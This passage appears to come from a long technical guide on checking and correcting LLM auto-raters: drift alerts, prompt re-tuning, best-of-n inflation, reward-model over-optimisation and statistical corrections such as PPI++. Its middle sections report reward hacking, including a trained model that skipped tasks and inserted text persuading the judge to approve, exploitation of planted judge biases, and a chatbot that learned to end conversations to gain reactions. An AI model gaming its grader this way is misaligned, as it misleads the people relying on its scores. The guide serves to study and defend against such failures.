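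No alert fired during the five-week test, so nobody has yet seen this response work on live output. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their experiments lasted months, while the shifts they are preparing for may take years. In the test, viewers who received the messages watched slightly more titles that were new to them than the control group did, but the control group received no messages, so the comparison does not show what the auto-raters contributed.

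### How forgiving the alert rule is

Five weeks without an alert could mean that the auto-raters stayed accurate or that the rule is too forgiving. Each week, Netflix compares every human rater with the majority label for each message and does the same for the auto-rater. An alert fires if the auto-rater scores below

mean of the raters' scores − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

The standard deviation measures how far apart the raters' scores are. Netflix applies the rule to specificity, sensitivity, and the share of bad messages that the auto-rater rejects for the right reason. It checks the whole sample first, then the new titles separately.

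The table applies the rule to three invented groups of raters.

| Raters' scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Alert below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96, 0.92, 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 0.98, 0.88, 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| 0.96, 0.92, 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

Between the first row and the second, the average rater's score falls by four points, but the limit for the auto-rater falls by sixteen. In the third row, a single poor rater lowers the limit to 0.43. If these scores were specificities, the auto-rater could miss more than half of bad messages without setting off an alert.

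Kong and colleagues argue that the limit should move because people disagree more when a week's messages are harder, and it would be unfair to expect more of the auto-rater than of people. That is reasonable when harder messages cause the disagreement. But raters also disagree when one of them is tired or new, or when the guidelines are vague, and the rule then allows a worse auto-rater for no good reason.

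The limit also moves by chance, because three scores are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. Suppose the raters' long-run average is 0.92 and their true standard deviation is 0.04. Even if the three scores averaged exactly 0.92 every week, the limit would typically vary between about 0.77 and 0.91. An auto-rater that scored 0.85 every week would set off an alert in some weeks and not in others.

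A less obvious flaw makes the rule stricter. Each human rater helps decide the majority label, but the auto-rater does not. Suppose three raters and an auto-rater each judge 90% of messages correctly and make their mistakes independently. Each rater will match the majority 91% of the time, because a rater is outvoted only when both others disagree. The auto-rater will match it about 88% of the time, although it is just as accurate. If all four are right only 80% of the time, the raters will match the majority 84% of the time and the auto-rater about 74%, which widens the gap to about ten points.

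Noisier raters therefore lower the limit but also put the auto-rater at a greater disadvantage. These effects may partly cancel out, but a team shouldn't rely on that. It could remove the voting advantage by comparing both the auto-rater and each rater with the remaining raters, as in the alternative annotator test. It could also add a fixed minimum, such as a specificity of 0.80, that applies however much the raters disagree. A hard week might then cause an occasional false alarm, which would take up a few hours of somebody's time.

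### Problems that agreement scores miss

The weekly reading was useful even without an alert. Besides the mismatched stand-up specials, Netflix's reviewers repeatedly found messages whose verdict depended on how confidently they were worded, even when the recommendation was sound. They also found messages that met all three mandatory criteria but were still confusing or oddly framed.

Perfect agreement between human raters and the auto-rater would not rule out problems of this kind. If the guidelines don't cover confusing messages, a human rater and an auto-rater who both follow them will pass such a message. A team that asks its raters only for pass or fail verdicts could collect thousands of labels without learning that a rule was missing.

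When Netflix revises its guidelines to deal with such a problem, it also retunes the affected auto-raters. The revision changes the grading standard, so agreement figures from before and after it are not directly comparable. The seller's supervisors would face the same issue after adding their rule about second cracked kettles.

### Re-tuning after a shift

*PromptOps* describes what can happen when software automatically re-tunes an auto-rater's prompt. The researchers used conversations with shopping chatbots in German and English. The correct score for each conversation came from three human annotations on a scale from 1 to 5. The auto-raters used either OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano or an openly available version of Google's Gemma 4, and each run covered 500 conversation turns.

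The researchers abruptly changed the mix of high-scoring and low-scoring conversations after item 214 to imitate a shift in traffic. The software updated the prompt on a schedule, after items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. One tuning method, rubric rewriting, had a stronger model write twelve new rubrics, tested them along with the current one, and kept the best. GEPA had a language model analyze past errors and propose new prompts. SIMBA added rules or worked examples drawn from past cases.

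The table shows results from one of the three types of stream. Each figure is the reduction in average error compared with an unchanged prompt, so a negative figure means the re-tuned prompt did worse.

| Auto-rater and method | Before the shift | Just after the shift | After the next update | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, rubric rewriting (small) | 54.3% | −8.4% | −3.9% | 31.8% |
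| GPT-5.4 nano, GEPA and selected examples | 50.6% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4, rubric rewriting (large) | 59.2% | −11.0% | 16.0% | 38.6% |
| Gemma 4, SIMBA (medium) | 58.7% | 31.3% | 45.8% | 51.0% |

Re-tuning helped a great deal while the traffic stayed the same, but much of that benefit disappeared when the traffic changed. All four auto-raters recovered part of the loss, but none regained its full earlier advantage. Across all three types of stream, each of the twelve set-ups ended with less error than the untouched prompt, though for most the advantage was smaller than before the shift.

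The worst case was in another type of stream, where GPT-5.4 nano with medium-sized rubric rewriting had an average error of 0.36 points before the shift and 1.10 just after it. The next update raised the error to 1.33, more than twice that of the untouched prompt. The error fell to 0.44 only after the last update, about 200 conversations after the shift.

The way the software chose between prompts may explain the delay. By default, it tested new candidates on the conversations used as training material for the previous update. For the update at item 265, these were items 96 to 163, all from before the shift, so the software chose a prompt for the new traffic based on results from the old traffic. At the last update, about half of the test conversations came from after the shift.

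Some of the tests were also very small. The smallest version of rubric rewriting compared 13 rubrics on five conversations, so the winner may often have won by luck. The seller would do better to compare new prompts on a few dozen labelled replies from after the refurbished-kettle sale, then test the best one on older labelled replies. A person who has to approve the new rubric, as at Netflix, needs both sets of results.

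### Updating on a schedule or after errors

A fixed schedule can leave an auto-rater with a bad prompt for a long time, since the traffic may change just after an update. *PromptOps* therefore also tests updating the prompt whenever the average error over the last 20 or 50 conversations reaches 0.4 or 0.6 points. This test covers only GPT-5.4 nano, two tuning methods and one type of stream.

The most responsive setting, with 20 conversations and a limit of 0.4, did best. It had an overall error of 0.47 with rubric rewriting and 0.49 with GEPA, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 on the fixed schedule. Seven of the eight error-triggered set-ups did at least as well as the schedule. (The paper elsewhere gives 0.55 for what appears to be the same scheduled GEPA set-up, which would reduce the advantage of two of the eight to 0.01.)

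This does not show that waiting for errors is better than following a schedule, because the benefit may have come from updating more often. Even the best auto-rater had an average error above 0.4, so the most sensitive trigger probably fired almost every time it collected another 20 conversations. That would allow up to 25 updates in a run, while the schedule had six. A schedule with as many updates as the trigger might have done just as well. For rubric rewriting, the less sensitive trigger, with 50 conversations and a limit of 0.6, had an error of 0.56, slightly worse than the schedule.

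In both approaches, the software also received a human score for every conversation as soon as the auto-rater had graded it, and it treated that score as correct. Few companies could match this advantage. The researchers call such feedback "oracle-like" and accept that in practice it would be sparse, late, noisy and sometimes disputed.

Even the responsive trigger becomes slow when labels are sparse. If the seller handles 50 cases a day and its supervisors grade five of them, collecting 20 labels takes four days, during which the agent sends 200 replies. A window of 50 labels takes ten days to fill and covers 500 replies, as many as an entire run of the experiment.

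Noisy labels cause a different problem, because the measured error includes the supervisors' mistakes as well as the auto-rater's. A week of careless grading could push the average over the limit and start an update even though the auto-rater was working well. The software would then rewrite the prompt to match the careless labels, and the new prompt would seem better when tested on equally careless labels.

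## Systems tuned to please the auto-rater

The refurbished-kettle sale changed the support agent's replies for reasons unrelated to the auto-rater. But when the seller uses the auto-rater's scores to choose between replies or to train the agent, more and more of the high-scoring replies are ones that the auto-rater overrates.

### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose the agent drafts five replies to one customer, the auto-rater scores each out of 10, and the software sends the highest-scoring draft. The supervisors later score the same five drafts.

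| Draft | Supervisors' score | Auto-rater's error | Auto-rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| C | 6 | +3 | 9 |
| D | 7 | +1 | 8 |
| E | 4 | −3 | 1 |

This auto-rater's scores are neither too high nor too low on average, and they correlate at 0.75 with the supervisors' scores. But the software sends draft C, which is only average, and the auto-rater ranks the best draft third. A draft can reach the top by being good or by being overrated, so the winner's score is usually too high.

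The more drafts the auto-rater chooses from, the more the top score overstates that draft's quality. Suppose quality and the auto-rater's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one point. On average, half of a draft's lead over the mean score then reflects better quality. The best-scoring of 16 drafts will score about 2.5 points above average and be about 1.25 points better. The best-scoring of 100 will score about 3.5 points above average and be about 1.8 points better, so more drafts still give a better reply in this case.

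Quality can fall if some bad drafts get very high scores. Suppose one draft in 50 has a feature that always earns full marks from the auto-rater, although the supervisors would fail the reply. With one draft per customer, the agent sends such a reply 2% of the time. With five drafts to choose from, it does so 10% of the time, and with 50, 64% of the time. As the number of drafts grows, replies may therefore improve at first, because the software weeds out ordinary bad drafts, and then get worse.

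*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that selection can produce this kind of inflation without any training. Language models judged 1,920 candidate programs, and unit tests showed which ones worked. When the judges picked the best of 16, their scores could diverge from the test results in a direction that depended on whether their instructions were strict or lenient.

One remedy is to choose at random among the high-scoring outputs, with better odds for higher scores, so that one mistakenly high score matters less. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this on models that control robots and calls it a modest mitigation.

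### How training differs from a change in traffic

In the earlier example, the auto-rater caught 95% of replies with wrong refund dates but only 20% of those based on the wrong policy. Suppose the seller trains the agent and rewards it whenever the auto-rater passes a reply. A reply with a wrong date gets the reward 5% of the time, one based on the wrong policy 80%, and a good one 90%. Training will strongly discourage wrong dates but barely discourage using the wrong policy.

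At first this helps the seller. If wrong dates fall from 160 to 20 per 1,000 replies and wrong policies stay at 40, the true pass rate rises from 80% to 94%. But the auto-rater now catches only 27 of the 60 bad replies, so its specificity drops from 80% to 45%.

The refurbished-kettle sale also lowered specificity, but a sale of new kettles could have raised it. Training predictably lowers it, because the mistakes that remain are the ones the auto-rater tends to miss. In the worst case, the agent finds a kind of bad reply that passes more than 90% of the time. Such a reply is rewarded more often than a good one, so further training will replace good replies with bad ones.

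Scores can also become too high to distinguish between answers. In one training run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), for 41% of prompts, all eight answers received full marks, so the training process could no longer use the rubric score to identify the better ones.

### The 2022 reward-model experiments

These are examples of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect with reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model learns from human comparisons to score answers, and developers then use the scores to train a language model.

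Measuring true quality throughout training would have required a huge number of human labels, so the OpenAI team used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team used those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by picking the best of *n* answers or by reinforcement learning.

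The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-*n* selection, the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original ones. The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

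Larger proxies and more training data raised gold scores. A penalty for moving far from the original model only had the same effect as stopping early, since it didn't improve quality at a given distance. The team points out that simple random noise, like that in the bell-curve example, can't explain why quality fell, because with such noise it would keep rising with the proxy's score.

The experiment shows how one model's scores diverge from another's, but it did not test whether human judgements would follow the same curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, but also had no human raters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) provides a more independent check. While the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose but the model's results on Codeforces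 programming contests got worse.

### Training with language-model judges

Since 2025, several teams have repeated this kind of experiment with language models that grade against a rubric. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 30B to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the same model as the grader. The grader's scores kept rising, but scores from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4 began to diverge from them after about 120 training steps, so the team chose the version from step 100. They also had people judge the result.

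Twenty-five machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing the trained model's plans with the original model's on 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of their judgements and gave them an average score of 7.9 out of 10, up from 7.3 for the original model's. But on feasibility, they preferred the trained model's plans in only 36% of comparisons. The frozen grader had rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort during training, while Claude had rated them as decreasingly efficient.

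Training against an auto-rater can therefore produce real improvements, at least if the team stops in time. The experts judged only one version, so Claude's scores are the only evidence of a decline after step 120.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, followed the decline for longer. They trained the smaller Qwen3 8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The score GPT-4o mini gave on those questions climbed to 72%, while the score Claude gave peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell. In a similar experiment on science questions, the score Claude gave fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

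If Claude were consistently stricter, all its scores would be lower by the same amount. That could explain a gap between the two curves, but not why Claude's falls while the other rises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's errors might still have changed as the answers changed.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the share of rubric criteria newly credited by the training judge that three frontier models all rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the score of the model trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when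 training ended.

A better judge solved only part of the problem, because the rubric was incomplete. The three frontier models preferred the trained medical model's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

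A second auto-rater can also overrate a system tuned to please the first. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B and then trained language models against them. When the judges gave a score directly, their scores for the models rose, but GPT-OSS-120B's scores eventually fell. When the judges reasoned before scoring, GPT-OSS-120B's scores rose too.

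When the researchers read the answers behind this apparent success, they found that one model had learned to avoid the task and add text that persuaded the judge to approve. All of the roughly 100 outputs they inspected followed this strategy. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which they had not used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this 8-billion-parameter model scored 90% on the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5. Repeated changes to GPT-OSS-120B's grading prompt didn't stop the strategy.

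Lighter optimisation has caused less trouble. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) tuned prompts with a Llama 3.3 judge, and these prompts still beat a rival method's when judges from other model families rescored the answers. In *Autorubric* (2026), training raised the average score from 0.756 to 0.795 with the training judge and from 0.772 to 0.795 with another model as judge, although the two judges graded different samples of answers.

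People's reactions can be a poor check on a model that was trained to earn them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions and testing three versions on at least a million prompts each. The more weight the training gave to predicted reactions, the more real ones the chatbot received. But the most heavily optimised version also started ending conversations unnecessarily. The researchers found this by examining the responses, because the reaction count had only risen. The thumbs-up ratings used in training the sycophantic GPT-4o had a similar weakness.

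### Correcting for length, and biases nobody has found

Length bias is easy to exploit because a system can raise its score by writing longer answers. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark in which a language model compares each system's answers with a baseline's, had this problem. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction, which *RainbowPO* (2024) explains. A logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the question, the system and the difference in length between the two answers. The benchmark then estimates how often the system would win if both answers were the same length.

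Suppose a system wins 60% of its comparisons. Its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1, and the natural logarithm of the odds is 0.41. If longer answers account for 0.30 of this in the regression, the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%.

Correcting for length raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's, which is based on people's votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. But the correction needs both long and short answers from each system. If a system always writes at length, the regression can't separate the effect of length on the judge's ratings from the effect of everything else in the answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this.

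Correcting for one bias leaves a system free to exploit others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that adding a length correction to training did not reduce over-optimisation and might have worsened it. Goel and colleagues capped research plans at 750 words, but the plans still became more complicated than the experts liked.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a judge to study how a model finds them. They gave Qwen3 4B a bonus for one superficial feature at a time, such as certain words or praise for its own answer. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight set-ups, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers. In the other two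 set-ups, the model never exploited the bonus during training.

A bias can therefore stay harmless for hundreds of steps and then do considerable damage. Training on medical questions without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Even if the seller saw no sign of exploitation after 400 steps, the next 100 could still be unsafe.

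Some defences don't require a team to know what the bias is. Yang and colleagues left out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that meeting a given criterion didn't always earn a reward. In the science experiment, leaving out about half of the criteria reduced the fall in Claude's score only from 21.5 points to 16.4. People who read the answers without a checklist can also notice faults that no correction covers, as Liu and colleagues did.

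### Keeping human labels out of tuning

Human labels can reveal these problems only if nobody has used them for tuning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that was tuned on ten cases and fit those cases rather than human judgement in general. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 20 of its 30 labelled samples for tuning and the other 10 for checking. Agreement on those 10 rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Separating the samples was sound, but 10 are too few to rule out luck.

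Even a set that nobody trains on becomes less reliable if a team keeps using it to make choices. Suppose the seller tests 20 versions of its grading prompt on the same 200 held-out replies, and every version would agree with the supervisors 80% of the time in the long run. Each measured agreement rate has a standard error of about 2.8 points. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of the 20 will typically appear to agree about 85% of the time, but its rate will drop back to about 80% on new replies. The effect is smaller if the versions are similar.

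The held-out set has then been used to pick a winner, as the auto-rater was with the five drafts, so the winning prompt came first partly by luck. If the engineers read the mistakes and write another 20 versions to fix them, the prompt will fit those 200 replies even more closely. The same happens if the seller repeatedly picks versions of the support agent by their human pass rate on one fixed set of test cases.

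The seller could avoid this by splitting each new batch of labelled replies. The engineers could use one part freely, while somebody else kept the other for the launch decision. Afterwards, the reserved labels could join the tuning pool, as Netflix's weekly labels do. The reserved replies must come from the newly trained agent, because older replies can't show what it has learned to exploit. They should also include many high-scoring replies, because overrated replies are concentrated among them.

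*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) similarly separated training from evaluation for a model that writes research reports. It tested the model with questions and rubrics that were not used in training, and with judges from different model families than the training judge. Because those judges might still share the training judge's weaknesses, three people also compared 30 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written each one. The paper treats this small sample only as a check on the direction of the result.

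## Correcting auto-rater scores with human labels

Human labels that nobody has used for tuning can also correct the pass rate. They let a team estimate what it would have been if people had graded every reply, and how far off that estimate might be.

### Solving for the true pass rate

The pass-rate equation gives the auto-rater's pass rate, p, in terms of the true pass rate, θ. A team knows p and wants θ, so it rearranges the equation:

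θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. At the start of the earlier example, the seller's auto-rater had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. It would therefore pass 90% of replies if all were good and 20% if all were bad, a range of 70 points. The measured 76% is 56 points above the bottom of that range, so the true pass rate is 56 / 70, or 0.80.

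The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. When the agent got worse and the auto-rater became more lenient, sensitivity changed to 0.95 and specificity to 0.68, while the pass rate stayed at 76%. The formula gives the correct answer of 70% with the new error rates but still gives 80% with the old ones, so a seller who relied on last year's labels would report a corrected figure ten points too high.

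Old labels can make the corrected pass rate less accurate than the raw one. During the sale of refurbished kettles, the true pass rate stayed at 80%, but specificity fell to 0.35 and the raw pass rate rose to 85%. With the old specificity of 0.80, the formula turns 85% into 93%.

### The margin of error

Suppose the supervisors now label 300 recent replies, chosen at random, and the auto-rater grades those and 10,000 others from the same week. It passes 76.1% of the 10,000. The supervisors pass 210 of the 300. The auto-rater passes 200 of those 210 and 29 of the 90 they fail. Its sensitivity is 0.952 and its specificity 0.678, so the formula gives a true pass rate of 69.6%.

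All three numbers in the formula are estimates. Chungpa Lee and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine their uncertainty in one confidence interval. Write *s* for sensitivity, *c* for specificity, *n* for the number of replies that only the auto-rater graded, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ for the numbers of good and bad replies in the calibration set. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the 95% margin of error is

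1.96 × √[ p(1 − p)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + θ² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ ] / (*s* + *c* − 1)

For the seller this comes to 5.8 points, so the interval runs from about 64% to 75%. The 10,000 auto-graded replies contribute only 5% of the variance, so auto-grading another 90,000 would barely narrow the interval. About 65% of the variance comes from specificity, which was estimated from 90 bad replies, and the rest comes from sensitivity.

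Lee and colleagues simulated an auto-rater with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, using 1,000 auto-graded answers and 200 human labels. An ordinary 95% interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where false passes and false failures cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the corrected intervals were also reliable, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

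A team can narrow the interval by choosing how many good and bad replies to label. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each to get rough error rates, then dividing the rest of the budget so that

*m*₀ / *m*₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − *c*) / (1 − *s*)]

This allocation puts more labels where the auto-rater makes more mistakes, but it also puts more on good replies when most replies pass. So a set filled with failures is useful for measuring specificity, but it is not always best for correcting a pass rate.

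For the seller, the rule gives about 165 good replies and 135 bad ones, and the margin shrinks from 5.8 points to 5.4. But nobody knows which replies are bad until a person has graded them, so at a failure rate of 30%, the supervisors would have to grade about 450 replies to find 135 bad ones.

### Human labels alone may be more precise

The seller could also ignore the auto-rater and use only the human labels. People passed 210 of the 300 labelled replies, or 70%, with a margin of error of 5.2 points. This interval is narrower than either corrected interval.

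This happens because the correction uses the 300 labels only to measure the auto-rater's error rates. It does not use the share of labelled replies that people passed, which is the most direct evidence in the labels.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is worth using. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 85%, it is always more precise to have humans label a random sample and report their pass rate. If both are 90%, the correction is more precise when the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier task for the judges.

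Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found much the same with newer models. They had each of eight models judge the answers of the other seven, making 56 pairs. The correction needed fewer human labels than random human grading for only 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. These counts favor the correction because they assume unlimited free auto-grading and ignore the work of finding the right mix of correct and incorrect answers.

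Raw accuracy was also a poor guide to a judge's value here. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting its scores would take four times as many labels as grading GPT-5.5 by hand. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were correct, so even a lenient judge would have been right about most of them. As a judge, GPT-5.5 was right about 89% of the answers from the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and correcting its scores would take about 30% fewer labels than grading by hand.

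### A small denominator

The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect auto-rater and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. As J shrinks, the correction magnifies any error in the numerator. An error of one percentage point in the raw pass rate becomes 1.4 points in the corrected rate when J is 0.70, and ten points when J is 0.10.

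In the first worked example, the auto-rater agreed with the supervisors on 91% of replies but caught only 30 of 100 bad ones. Its J is 0.28. The formula correctly turns the auto-rater's 95% pass rate into 90%, but the interval for specificity runs from about 22% to 40%. Uncertainty in specificity alone could therefore put the corrected pass rate anywhere from 86% to 93%.

An auto-rater that passes everything has a J of zero, so the formula gives 0 / 0 and can't produce a corrected pass rate. When J is just above zero, the formula gives a result, but it can be almost anything, including a pass rate below 0% or above 100%. Software that cuts such results off at 0% or 100% can make a meaningless estimate look reliable.

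### One calibration set for several systems

Labelling is expensive, so a team may want to measure its auto-rater's error rates once and use them for every system it tests. The seller might label replies from its current support agent, then use the same sensitivity and specificity to correct the scores of a proposed replacement. The correction is reliable only if the auto-rater makes mistakes at the same rates on both agents' replies.

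In May 2026, James Fiedler of the job site Indeed tested this shortcut in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged whether each answer's reasoning led to the correct choice, without seeing the choice itself. Fiedler used the benchmark's answer key in place of human labels. He used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for the comparison.

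In biology, Gemma 3 was truly better by 4.8 points. The table shows the estimated difference in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Corrected with Qwen's labels only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Corrected with separate labels for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

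The raw scores pointed the wrong way, and sharing the calibration set increased the error from 17.5 to 37.8 points with Mistral Large as the auto-rater and from 16.3 to 26.6 points with Gemma 4 31B. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Using the error rates measured on Qwen's answers, the formula counted Gemma 3's rejected answers as real mistakes and estimated Gemma 3's accuracy at 24%, when the true figure was 77%.

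The algebra explains why the correction could not fix the direction. When two systems share the same error rates, the specificity terms cancel out and the corrected difference is simply

(p of one system − p of the other) / J

As long as J is positive, the corrected difference has the same sign as the raw difference, and it is larger in magnitude because J is less than 1 for any imperfect auto-rater. Correcting scores with a shared calibration set can therefore exaggerate the difference in a wrong comparison, but it cannot reverse the result.

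Separate calibration sets removed the false confidence but needed twice as many labels, and the intervals were too wide to be useful. Mistral Large's J was only 0.09 for Gemma 3.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The two models were almost tied in mathematics, with Gemma 3 ahead by 0.3 points, yet the shared correction put it behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded a tie.

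The check also needs labels from both systems, which removes much of the saving expected from sharing. The seller would do better to label replies from both agents, especially because a stronger agent's mistakes tend to be harder to catch.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses the labels more fully. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine-learning predictions and few real measurements. For an average, it closely resembles a method that survey statisticians already used. A team adds two numbers:

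average auto-rater score on all outputs + average of (human score − auto-rater score) on a labelled random sample

With passes counted as 1 and fails as 0, the first number for the seller is 0.761. In the labelled sample, the supervisors passed 10 replies that the auto-rater failed, which each add 1 to the total difference, and failed 29 that it passed, which each subtract 1. The average difference is (10 − 29) / 300, or −0.063. Adding this to 0.761 gives an estimate of about 70%.

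The team never has to calculate sensitivity or specificity, and there is no small denominator. The margin of error is

1.96 × √[ variance of the differences / number of labels + variance of the auto-rater's scores / number of auto-graded outputs ]

If the auto-rater usually agrees with people, most of the differences are zero and their variance is small. For the seller, the margin is 4.1 points.

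Plain PPI gives the auto-rater's verdicts full weight, which can make its estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. The stricter auto-rater from the early comparison caught 80 of 100 bad replies but also rejected 175 of 900 good ones. Its verdicts differ from the supervisors' so often that the differences vary more than the human labels do. With 300 human labels and 10,000 auto-graded replies, plain PPI would be about as precise as 150 human labels alone.

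*PPI++* (2023) solves this with a weight, λ, that the method chooses from the data:

human average in the sample + λ × (auto-rater average on all outputs − auto-rater average in the sample)

The estimate is the human pass rate when λ is 0 and the plain PPI estimate when λ is 1. The seller's best λ is about 0.7. The auto-rater passed 76.3% of replies in the sample and 76.1% of the others, so the sample was probably a little easier than average. The method therefore lowers the human pass rate of 70% very slightly.

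The table compares the methods on the same 300 labels and 10,000 auto-graded replies.

| Method | Estimated pass rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw auto-rater score | 76.1% | 0.8 points |
| Human labels alone | 70.0% | 5.2 points |
| Error-rate correction | 69.6% | 5.8 points |
| PPI | 69.8% | 4.1 points |
| PPI++ | 69.8% | 3.9 points |

The raw score has by far the smallest margin and is the only figure whose interval misses the true pass rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found the same problem in comparisons of real models. When the judge was badly biased, none of the 90% intervals around the raw win rate contained the true rate. Intervals from PPI++ and similar methods contained it about as often as they should. According to Fiedler, that paper also found PPI++ more efficient than the error-rate correction for pass-or-fail verdicts.

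PPI++ also did better in Fiedler's comparisons, where each model had its own labels. In mathematics, its estimates of the difference between models were within a point of zero, and the intervals included the true value. In biology, it correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but it estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points when the true lead was 4.8, and most of the intervals missed the true value. Large corrections based on a poor judge are therefore still suspect, even with PPI++.

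### When an auto-rater saves labels

The saving from PPI++ depends on the squared correlation, ρ², between the auto-rater's scores and people's. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends estimating it before starting, perhaps from an earlier check of a similar auto-rater. If people label *n* of *N* outputs, the labels are worth about as many human labels as

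*n* / (1 − ρ² × (1 − *n*/*N*))

The seller's ρ² is 0.46, so its 300 labels, combined with its 10,000 auto-graded replies, give an estimate about as precise as 540 labels would give alone. The auto-rater from the first worked example has 91% agreement but a ρ² of only 0.15. With the same number of labels and auto-graded replies, its estimate would be only about as precise as one from 350 labels alone.

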